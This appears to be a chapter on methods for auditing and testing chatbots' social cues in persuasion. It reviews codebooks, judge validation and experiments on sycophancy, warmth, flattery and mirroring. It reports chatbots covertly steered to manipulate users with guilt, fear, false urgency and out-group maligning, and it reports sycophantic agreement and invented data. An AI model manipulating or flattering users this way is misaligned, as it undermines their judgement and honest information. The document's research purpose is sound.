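Before running an experiment with four groups, an evaluator needs a cue to test, and it makes sense to pick one that the model uses in unscripted replies. A transcript audit shows which social cues a model uses, how often, and when in a conversation. It measures propensity, the stand-in for process harm in the previous section. The counting is simple, but the result depends heavily on what the auditor decides to count.

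### Writing and applying a codebook

An audit starts with a codebook, which defines every label and gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as sycophantic if it was even slightly untruthful in order to reinforce what the user already believed, and 13% of replies qualified. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) counted a whole conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, which it could do just by softening its disagreement. Between 87% and 98% of conversations qualified, depending on the condition. The models and the users' messages also differed, but much of the gap must come from the different definitions of sycophancy.

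In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) suggest classifying sycophancy by whether the system goes along with a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling. They also separate flattery, which is overt and excessive praise, from ingratiation, which can be as subtle as conspicuous agreement. On their account, both differ from empathy because the flatterer acts out of self-interest. Coders can't use that last distinction, because a transcript doesn't show motives and, as Du and colleagues say, an AI system has no conscious goals. The codebook needs tests that coders can apply to the text, such as whether the praise credits the user with something specific and whether the user did it.

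Coders then go through each reply sentence by sentence. To classify a phrase, they can delete it and check whether the reply loses a claim that bears on the chatbot's conclusion. If it does, the phrase is argument content, and if it doesn't, a compliment or friendly remark is a social cue. Some sentences need both labels. For example, "Someone as organised as you would get a lot out of the plan" compliments the user and also makes a claim, probably a bad one, about who benefits.

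Coders can't identify two of the cues, favours and mirroring, from a single sentence. To recognise a favour, they have to check what the user asked for, because the table of dates would have been ordinary service if she had requested it. Mirroring is a relation between the user's message and the reply, so detecting it requires a measure of similarity. Frantzi and colleagues tracked how close each turn came in meaning to what the user had said, but two people discussing the same subject will score as close on such a measure even if neither imitates the other. One remedy is to compare each reply with messages from other users on the same topic, and to count only how much more closely it resembles this user's wording.

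### Checking the coders and the judge

At least two people should label the same sample independently, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an item yes. The correction matters most for rare cues. When Kran and colleagues compared sycophancy labels from one judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with human labels, the two agreed on 89% of replies, but kappa was only 0.27. Both labelled replies no so often that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. Agreement on the replies labelled yes was 35%.

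An average agreement score can hide poor agreement on rare cues. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) had two expert annotators label 53 chatbot replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.847 with all the labels pooled but 0.597 with each technique weighted equally, which suggests that they agreed less on the techniques that seldom came up. An evaluator interested in favours or compliments should report kappa for those cues separately.

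Few teams can label thousands of replies by hand, so most use a second language model as a judge and check its labels against human ones. Frantzi and colleagues hand-coded 57 of their 452 transcripts. They refined the judge's instructions on 38 of these and tested it on the other 19, where it agreed with the human coder 92.1% of the time on average. Testing on separate transcripts is good practice, but if a label fits nine in ten conversations, a judge that always applied it would do about as well. Frantzi and colleagues also chose a judge from a different developer than the chatbot's. Kran and colleagues' results support this precaution, because their Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

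Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most. Their validation set had 499 model turns from 271 conversations, with 5,401 labels from crowdworkers, experts and the researchers. On clear examples, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives, and had two people label each one. Accuracy on this set was 57.3%. On a small number of these hard cases, experts agreed with the judge more than with laypeople, but their agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance. Akbulut and colleagues take the experts' closer agreement with the judge as a sign that it had learned a more stable, if conservative, notion of the cues. It seems more natural to conclude that borderline manipulation has no settled labels for a judge to learn.

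Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low rate. Suppose that 5% of replies contain a cue, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the clean replies. It will flag 4.5% of all replies correctly and 4.75% wrongly, for a measured rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true one. A good safeguard is to run the judge on conversations where the model has no reason to persuade anyone. Akbulut and colleagues did this with simulated users, and the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies, so false alarms can't explain much of the higher rates they report elsewhere.

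### Per reply and per conversation

The same transcripts can yield a low rate of cues per reply and a high rate per conversation. If 8.8% of replies contain a cue, and the cues fall independently, 37% of conversations with five replies will contain at least one. The figure will be lower if the cues cluster in a few conversations. An audit should report the rate per reply to show how often the model uses a cue, the rate per conversation to show how many people encounter one, and the length of the conversations.

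Audits that score only the first reply can miss cues that appear later. The 660 prompts in DarkBench are all single messages. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an audit of 26 models, also scored replies to opening messages, but it cites earlier work showing that most humanlike chatbot behaviours first appear after several turns. It therefore added 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening. Multi-turn conversations are even more necessary for testing favours and concessions, since a concession can come only after an objection.

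### Eight cues and 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the largest study to combine an audit with measured effects on people. It had nine sub-studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with short arguments. Both the chatbot and the cards favoured one side. Participants then rated their position again and chose whether to act on it.

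The researchers gave the chatbot one of two sets of instructions. Under explicit steering, they told it to use particular manipulative cues to pursue a covert goal. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the covert goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

The actions differed by domain. In public policy, people could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

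The judge looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the user's perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user. In the public policy conversations, at least one of these cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

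The table shows how many people changed their beliefs, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the chatbot's position moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Flipped" means that someone who leaned toward the opposite position crossed the midpoint.

| Belief change | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
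|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the chatbot beat the cards under both sets of instructions. The results under the two sets did not differ significantly, although one set produced more than three times as many replies with manipulative cues as the other. Petition signing followed the same pattern, at about 40% after explicit steering, 39% after non-explicit steering and 34% after the cards. Donations did not differ significantly between any of the three groups.

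The data are too imprecise to show that manipulative cues don't work. For flipped beliefs in public policy, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two chatbots runs from a few points in favour of non-explicit steering to nearly ten points in favour of explicit steering. The instructions also changed more than the number of cues. A chatbot that uses part of its replies to make people feel guilty may have less room for evidence, so a loss of argument content could have cancelled out a real effect of the cues.

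Explicit steering sometimes did better in the other domains, strengthening more beliefs in finance and both strengthening and flipping more in health. Whether cues were responsible is unknown, because Akbulut and colleagues had validated their judge only on public policy and didn't count cues elsewhere. Oddly, the health chatbot without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found unusually convincing, and participants rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

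Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people changed their minds more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. The study tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so only the directions of these correlations deserve much attention, and even those are hard to interpret. For example, a chatbot may appeal to fear because the user is resisting, in which case the appeal would accompany the failure to persuade without causing it.

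The choice of cues is a bigger limitation for studying automatic social responses. The team took its eight cues from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues, after experts judged them the most important to track as threats to people's ability to deliberate. Flattery, mirroring, warmth and favours are not among them, so a model could praise every user in every reply and still score zero on this audit. Several of the eight aren't social cues in the sense used here. False promises and false deadlines are untrue claims made as part of an argument, and doubt about a news source may be a good reason if the source is unreliable. Guilt and pressure to conform come closest to being social cues.

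### Does the amount of manipulation predict the change in belief?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested more directly whether detecting manipulation indicates how much people's beliefs change. In their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as how to deal with loneliness or whether to start investing. The researchers assigned them to six conditions that differed in whether the chatbot had a hidden incentive, whether that incentive was harmful or benign, and whether the chatbot knew the user's profile. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges.

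They then used prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to score all the conversations, and correlated the scores with how much each person's belief changed. Most correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04, so those scores gave almost no information about whose beliefs changed. The exception was a general 1-to-5 rating of persuasiveness, whose correlation of 0.137 accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks.

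Models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the conversation. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. This is a real improvement, but the comparison with the detectors favors the predictors. The predictors were also given the person's first rating, which is informative by itself because somebody who starts at 95 can hardly move up. The researchers also compared the predictions with the direction and size of the change, but compared the detectors with only the size, much of which may be noise because the median change was near zero.

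The voice study by Frantzi and colleagues comes closest to separating cues from arguments within an audit. It involved 616 people in Britain. Some spoke with GPT-4o for up to twelve minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, and the rest recorded their own views without talking to it. The researchers assigned the chatbot one of the two positions or none, and never told it to persuade. They coded what the chatbot argued separately from how it managed the conversation, using labels such as evidence, validation, hedging and changing the subject.

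The chatbot arguing that feminism has not gone far enough shifted people's opinions toward its position by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale, compared with the control group. The chatbot arguing the opposite shifted opinions toward its position by 0.38 points. The more effective chatbot introduced evidence in 98% of conversations, compared with 88% for the less effective one. The less effective chatbot also hedged more and changed the subject about twice as often. When users disagreed with it, it addressed their stated reasons only a quarter of the time. About 87% of each chatbot's conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, though people found sycophantic conversations more persuasive and more pleasant.

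This pattern suggests that the arguments changed users' opinions, while the pleasantries mainly affected how users experienced the conversation. However, the finding about sycophancy is weaker than it looks. Only about 40 conversations were not sycophantic, so there were few to compare with, and the estimate is compatible with an effect as large as that of the less effective chatbot. The estimate may also hide opposite effects in the two conditions. If sycophancy helps a chatbot persuade, it should move opinions down the scale in one condition and up in the other, so a single estimate pooled over both would be near zero even if the effect were strong. The study does establish that users' sense of being persuaded is a poor guide to whether they were, which is reason enough not to rely on satisfaction surveys.

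### How far a rate carries over

Even with good labels and a good judge, an audit's rate applies only to the situations it sampled. Kran and colleagues tested 14 models, all since superseded, with prompts meant to elicit dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. On average, 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, ranging from 30% to 61% by model. That average combines quite different behaviors. The most common, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text that the user had asked the model to rephrase, which isn't a social cue. The next, at 77%, was fostering a sense of friendship, but those prompts came from users who said they were lonely and asked for a friend, so the figure doesn't measure how often models offer friendship unasked.

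Poungpeth and colleagues measured how often chatbots use persuasive techniques in conversations that don't call for persuasion. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions and had language models play users with 15 styles of response. They then simulated 6,000 conversations with five chatbots, sometimes instructing the chatbots to be persuasive. Without that instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

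The rate is almost 100% mostly because the codebook counts an appeal to logic as a technique, so any helpful answer that gives a reason will qualify. Logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. The breakdown by technique is more useful than the total. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% of replies overall but in 53.1% of those about mental health, and chatbots gave compliments about as often as people did. Poungpeth and colleagues link the chatbots' frequent use of logic and evidence to Petty and Cacioppo's central route, but we can't tell from a transcript which route a reader took.

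In the data from Akbulut and colleagues, cue rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real participants, at 64.5% against 30.3% under explicit steering and 22.3% against 8.8% without it. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people talk. Simulations are inexpensive and harm nobody, so they are a sensible way to find cues worth studying, but their rates need checking against real conversations.

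How much a model manipulates also depends on the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In the first five, the models bargained over tokens, debated in front of AI jurors, contributed to a common fund, sold products to a scripted buyer, or rated candidates on a committee. The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of these five settings. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales. They then compared the rankings using Spearman correlation (rho), which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average rho over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four pairs had a negative rho.

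With only six models, a single correlation is very imprecise. The sales score counted misleading answers, which measures propensity, while the debate score measured the change in jurors' beliefs, which is closer to efficacy. None of the targets were human, and the scores mostly concern deception, so auditors can't use the study to rank models by their use of praise or favours. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model has a single level of manipulativeness that any convenient test can measure. In the sales setting, product quality influenced misleading answers far more than instructions or incentives did, so an audit of a shopping assistant should include products that an honest seller would advise against.

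### Coding when the cues appear

Coders mark events by turn, because a rate per reply doesn't distinguish a compliment in a greeting from one just before a sales pitch. In the chatbot's replies, they mark each compliment, favour, concession and request, counting any recommendation to buy, sign or believe something as a request. In the user's messages, they mark each refusal, doubt or counterargument as resistance. For concessions, they should note whether the chatbot gave up a claim because the user had refuted it or retreated from a large request to a smaller one, since only the retreat resembles the technique Cialdini studied.

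The evaluator decides in advance what counts as "just before". Suppose the audit covers 150 conversations of twelve replies, and each conversation has one recommendation somewhere after the first reply. If "just before" means the reply containing the request and the reply before it, 300 replies are near a request and 1,500 are elsewhere. The counts in this table are invented.

| Replies containing a compliment | Near a request | Elsewhere |
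|---|---|---|
| User had just shared her own work | 76 of 200 (38%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| User had not | 8 of 100 (8%) | 104 of 1,300 (8%) |
| All replies | 84 of 300 (28%) | 180 of 1,500 (12%) |

The upper rows compare users in similar situations, and there the chatbot pays compliments equally often whether or not it is about to recommend something. In the bottom row, which combines these situations, compliments are more than twice as common before a recommendation. This is because the chatbot compliments people who have just shown it a letter or a plan, and it also tends to make recommendations then, having just learned what they need. If the rate among these users had been 38% near a recommendation and 15% elsewhere, we would still suspect the chatbot of timing its compliments to its recommendations.

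Real chatbots probably behave much like this invented one. Du and colleagues argue that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, appearing after a user has expressed a view or a feeling, whereas a skilled human flatterer creates the occasion for praise. In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, compliments were 16.4 percentage points more common when the simulated user told a personal story. The user's previous message is therefore the first thing to hold constant. Position in the conversation is another, since compliments may be more common at the start and requests more common towards the end.

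For resistance, the evaluator compares replies that directly follow a refusal or a doubt with other replies in the same conversation, because stubborn users may differ from compliant ones in many ways, including how long they talk. This comparison would also help interpret the association between appeals to fear and failed persuasion in the Akbulut study. If those appeals mostly come right after resistance, the association is weak evidence about whether fear works. Replies in one conversation resemble each other, so the evaluator should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, not single replies. Treating 1,800 replies as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

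A pattern that survives these checks only describes how the model behaves. An auditor can show, for example, that an assistant praises tenants more often when it is about to recommend a subscription. This is useful even before anyone measures the effect, because the company can ask why its product does this and change it. But the audit can't show whether the praise led tenants to subscribe, since they might have done so anyway, or why any of them responded to it. Testing whether the timing changes their decisions requires an experiment that randomises when the praise comes.

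## Changing one social cue while the arguments stay the same

Varying when a chatbot praises people is one version of a more general experiment. The evaluator writes the arguments in advance, randomly assigns people to a chatbot with or without a particular social cue, and compares what the groups believe or do afterwards. If the cue is the only difference between the chatbots, any difference between the groups beyond chance is the cue effect. The evaluator has to check that people noticed the cue, because they may miss a change of tone that looks obvious on paper. The evaluator also has to check that the chatbot made the same claims to everyone, because a language model told to change its tone may also change what it argues.

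### The flood-barrier experiment

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used this design to test two cues at once. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about an invented city, Harborview, which was considering a flood barrier called StormShield. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

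Because the project was invented, participants had no prior opinion about it. But their answers also had no consequences, so participants may have thought less carefully than they would about their own money.

The researchers wrote the counterarguments beforehand and gave the assistant the same ones in every condition. They also gave it a template with a sentence that answered the question, three bullet points of explanation and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to re-evaluate the budget. Participants had to ask the assistant a set list of questions before they could move on, though they could add their own. The number of questions matters because people who enjoy a conversation may ask more and so hear more arguments.

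The warm version opened each answer with one of three greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, which Yazan and colleagues call contextualisation. An analogy from a participant's job may also help them understand an argument, so tailoring isn't purely a social cue. About 100 people talked to each of the four versions. The table shows how far their confidence in the experts fell on average.

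| Fall in confidence, in points | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tailored | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Tailored | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant persuaded people most, though not significantly more than the warm, tailored one. Warmth alone reduced the effect by 7.5 points, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.1. If the two reductions had added up, the warm, tailored assistant would have raised confidence in the experts by about 3 points. It lowered confidence by 8.2 points instead, an interaction of about +11.

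Testing warmth only on tailored assistants would have shown an increase of about 4 points, and averaging over tailored and untailored assistants would have shown a reduction of just under 2 points. Neither result would have been distinguishable from zero. A cue's effect therefore holds only for the combination of other cues present during the test, so evaluators should use the combination found in the real product.

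Neither cue detectably changed what people decided. Of the 291 participants who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant, ranging from 54% to 60% across the four versions. Yazan and colleagues count that switch as following the assistant's advice, because the assistant had argued that the budget was too high. However, the decisions are a much less sensitive measure than the confidence ratings. With the plain assistant, 60% switched, compared with 58% with the warm, untailored one, and the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 19 percentage points lower with warmth to 13 higher. The data are therefore compatible with no effect on decisions or a fairly large one.

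The effects on confidence are uncertain too. By the researchers' calculation, converted into points on the confidence scale, their sample had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9.5 points for either cue, or an interaction of about 13. The effects they estimated were smaller than these. When a study can reliably detect only large effects, smaller ones that reach significance tend to be overestimates, because lower estimates would not have been significant. The finding that warmth backfires needs a larger replication before anyone designs a product around it.

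All four groups heard the counterarguments, so the experiment measures cue effects when arguments are present, C(1) in the notation introduced earlier, but not the argument effect. Part of the 11.5-point fall may have come from answering the same question twice or from the assistant's closing invitation to reconsider. Measuring that part would require a group that heard no counterarguments.

### What else changed along with the cues

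The assistant received fixed arguments but wrote its own sentences, which differed between conditions. Tailored answers averaged 119 words and untailored ones 98. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where a higher score means easier text, the plain assistant scored 26, the warm one 34, the tailored one 40 and the one with both cues 44. These differences remained when the researchers scored only the bullet points, so they came from how the assistant worded the arguments and not only from its greetings.

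After Yazan and colleagues added readability to their statistical model, the effect of warmth was no longer significant. The effect of tailoring also lost significance when they added either length or readability. We can't conclude that readability was the real cause, because the cues themselves changed readability, and the model cannot separate the effect of a cue from the effects of the changes it caused. However, length cannot explain the interaction between tone and tailoring, because tailoring added the same 21 words in both tones but reduced persuasion only in the neutral one.

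Preventing such differences is better than correcting for them afterwards. The evaluator can write every answer in advance, or have the model generate each answer once and then edit it into a warm and a neutral version of equal length and difficulty. If the shorter version needs extra words, the added remarks should give no reason for the conclusion. The longer version should contain about as many such remarks, because irrelevant material can weaken relevant evidence. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the background references may have weakened the counterarguments in this way.

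The neutral assistant was itself fairly warm, so the experiment compared a warm assistant with a warmer one. Participants rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint, and the warm versions at 5.4. Tailoring also raised the neutral assistant's perceived warmth from 4.2 to 4.7, so the tailoring treatment included some warmth. A third version that was civil but brief would have shown whether a little warmth helps and more does harm.

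Yazan and colleagues offer several untested explanations for why the cues backfired. Praise and personal references may have revealed that the assistant was trying to persuade, or emojis may have made it seem less competent. The praise may also have sounded hollow, since many of the questions it praised came from the researchers' own list. If the emojis were the problem, warmth might still persuade in another form, such as sympathy or patience.

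Researchers can ask about warmth only after the outcome questions, as Yazan and colleagues did, because asking earlier would draw attention to the cue. They can also test the cue on separate participants, as Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) did in *The Bots of Persuasion* for eight chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. These 193 participants recognised whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic 89% of the time, but whether it was authoritative or submissive only 59% of the time. When a chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than one in four recognised it as submissive.

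In the main study, 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots for three minutes and then decided how much of a virtual ten euros to give. Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, at the edge of significance, even though people rated them less trustworthy and less competent. This is a reason to measure what people do rather than rely on how they rate a chatbot.

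The donation study can't isolate the effect of style, because the instructions changed the arguments too. The rational chatbots used statistics, while the emotional ones told personal stories. The pessimistic chatbots focused on loss and death and were told never to mention hope, while the optimistic ones described successes. All eight could invent data or stories to suit their character. If donations had differed, the cause might have been the tone, the type of evidence or how the chatbots described the animals' prospects. Donations did not differ, but one of these effects may have cancelled out another.

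An earlier experiment that Vonschallen and colleagues describe separated personality from information more clearly. In it, 113 participants discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices with a GPT-4 agent. Instructing the agent to be extraverted, assertive and expressive had no significant effect on whether people followed its recommendations, but giving it information about the user or the choice made it more persuasive. Vonschallen and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that the personality instructions were weaker than the other treatments.

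### Why a warm model needs fixed arguments

The simplest way to make a warm chatbot is to tell or train a model to be warm and then let it answer freely. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that this can change the content of the answers. They took 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, had the model's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

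On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and on medical questions it was 8.6 points higher. The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, as when a user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

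Instructing a model to be warm had similar effects to training it to be warm, but smaller and less consistent. This result is more relevant to most persuasion experiments, because researchers usually change a chatbot's tone by instruction. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at staying accurate in a friendly tone, but an evaluator would need to check this.

If a warm chatbot and a neutral one both answer freely, and more users of the warm one end up believing something false, its tone might have made them less critical. The warm chatbot might also have agreed with users more often or left out a correction, which is a difference in argument content. Keeping the arguments fixed rules out this second explanation. To confirm that they stayed fixed, coders can mark which of the planned claims appear in each transcript and whether the chatbot added any others. Removing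 the greetings and emojis first keeps the coders from knowing which version they are reading.

An experiment with fixed arguments no longer represents the product, because people who use a warm chatbot are exposed to its altered answers as well as its tone. A company deciding whether to release the chatbot needs to know the combined effect. To measure that effect and its two parts, an evaluator can collect answers from the warm model and the original, list the claims in each, and write up both lists in both tones, which gives four versions. Comparing the warm model's claims in the warm tone with the original's claims in the original tone gives the combined effect. Comparing the two tones for the same list gives the effect of tone, and comparing the two lists in the same tone gives the effect of the altered claims.

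### Warmth

The evaluator writes out each claim from a numbered list once and uses the same wording in a warm and a neutral version. The two versions differ only in greetings, sign-offs and the phrases between claims. The warm version must not offer reassurance about the outcome, because "don't worry, the plan will take care of this" is a claim about the plan. It should also avoid "you're right" unless the neutral version agrees with the user too.

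The neutral version must not add a cue of its own. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several chatbot styles, including a friend and a health department, with community health workers in India. The workers followed only 9.1% of the official chatbot's incorrect answers and trusted 90.5% of its correct ones, while the friendly style encouraged uncritical acceptance. But an official style adds authority as well as removing friendliness. One worker said the official style made her slow down and compare an answer she already knew. The safer results may therefore come more from the formality than from the lack of warmth.

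A useful addition is to vary whether the chatbot is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot. The questions were obscure, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, selected at random, and participants could look things up elsewhere. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one.

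This design applies the quality criterion to warmth by testing whether the cue makes people worse at telling good answers from bad. The flood-barrier experiment couldn't test this because its question had no right answer, so a change of mind was neither an improvement nor a mistake. Warmth may have seemed to matter only for wrong answers because people already accepted most of the right ones, but the additional agreement was still with wrong answers.

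Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a broader version of the cue on 477 adults who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants trusted a highly conversational version more than a less conversational one. The experiment also varied whether people could verify the information.

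According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), all participants went through the same prepared dialogue, so the false claims did not depend on what a model wrote. The conversational version added greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat, and displayed its answers letter by letter as if typing. We can't tell which of these features increased trust. Recalling what someone said is also more than a social cue, because it can be evidence that the assistant took it into account.

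Liao and Sundar's explanation is that the conversational style weakened a heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. The style did not make people think the assistant more accurate or objective. However, the researchers randomised only the style and measured the belief, so people may instead have come to trust the assistant first and then described it as less machine-like. The study measured trust and credibility, but not whether anyone would act on the advice.

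These results conflict less than they seem to. Warmth increased trust in false health information and agreement with wrong answers to trivia questions, but reduced persuasion in a dispute with experts. In the first two cases, participants had asked the chatbot for information. In the third, they had already read an expert assessment, and praise from an assistant arguing the other side may have looked like a sales tactic. This explanation is a guess after the fact, but it is easy to test by running the flood-barrier experiment with and without the expert assessment.

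### Flattery and its timing

The effect of a compliment may depend on when it comes. Before a request, it might put the user in a mood to agree. Between the request and her answer, it might make refusing feel ungracious. After she has agreed, it can't affect that decision, but it might make her more likely to agree the next time.

To test this, the evaluator writes one true compliment, such as "Your letter is clearly organised", and one plain remark of similar length, such as "Your letter is two pages long." The chatbot comments at all three points in every conversation, and the groups differ only in where the compliment replaces the plain remark. The chatbot then makes a second request, for instance to buy a set of letter templates.

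| Group | Before the first request | Between request and answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No praise | Plain remark | Plain remark | Plain remark |
| Praise before | Compliment | Plain remark | Plain remark |
| Praise after | Plain remark | Compliment | Plain remark |
| Praise for giving way | Plain remark | Plain remark | Compliment if she agreed, otherwise plain remark |

For praise before or after the request, the evaluator compares how many people in each group accept the first offer. Only people who accept the first offer receive praise for giving way, so the evaluator compares them with people in the no-praise group who also accepted it. Both had the same conversation up to that point. They shouldn't be compared with the refusers in their own group, because people who accept one offer are probably more likely to accept another. If the praised people accept the second offer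 more often, the praise had an effect. To find out whether it worked as a reward for giving way or simply as praise, the evaluator can add a group that hears the compliment after refusing.

None of the chatbot experiments in this section isolates the timing of flattery. The warm assistant in the flood-barrier experiment opened every answer with praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) instructed their chatbot to compliment users throughout the conversation. Of these experiments, theirs is still the most informative about flattery, because it separates praising users from agreeing with them.

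Sun and Wang had 224 people in the US discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral. Independently, it either adopted the user's view and argued only for that side, or kept presenting both advantages and drawbacks. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Perceived authenticity | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
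|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that both praised users and agreed with them seemed the least authentic, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". Without the praise, agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic, and one user concluded that it agreed because he was making good points. An audit that only counts compliments would therefore miss a chatbot that gains unearned trust by agreeing with users without praising them.

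The treatment was weak, however. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot at 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one at 4.81, a gap of 0.16 points, compared with 0.70 in an earlier test with other people. Sun and Wang report the smaller gap as significant, but it is about half the 95% margin of error implied by their standard errors. The complimentary chatbot's stock phrases also included "You're absolutely right!", which endorses the user's opinion and would have contradicted the rest of the message in the group that heard both sides.

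Attitudes towards driverless cars did not change significantly on average. This is weak evidence about whether flattery persuades, because the agreeable chatbot argued for the cars with supporters and against them with sceptics, and the two changes would cancel out. Sun and Wang therefore also counted how many people kept or strengthened their original view. The figure was highest for the neutral chatbot that adopted the user's view, at 72.9%, compared with 57.1% for the neutral one that presented both sides. But it combines people who became more convinced with people who did not move. The average change was smaller for the chatbot that adopted the user's view (0.40) than for the one that presented both sides (0.45), so the study provides no clear evidence that agreement strengthened anybody's opinion. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the chatbot a fixed conclusion and measuring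 how far people move towards it.

### Mirroring

A good test of mirroring gives one group a chatbot that copies each user's own style, and the other group a chatbot that copies the style of a different participant, selected at random for each user. Both groups then encounter the same range of styles, and the only difference is whether the style matches the user's own. Comparing mirroring with a chatbot that keeps its usual style would be less informative, because a chatbot that copies casual users becomes casual, which would mix the effect of being copied with the effect of casual language.

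The evaluator also needs a measure to confirm that the matched chatbots really matched. One approach uses function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, because these depend less on the subject than nouns and verbs do. If *u* is the share of the user's words that fall into one of these categories and *c* is the chatbot's share, the match is

*M* = 1 − |*u* − *c*| / (*u* + *c*)

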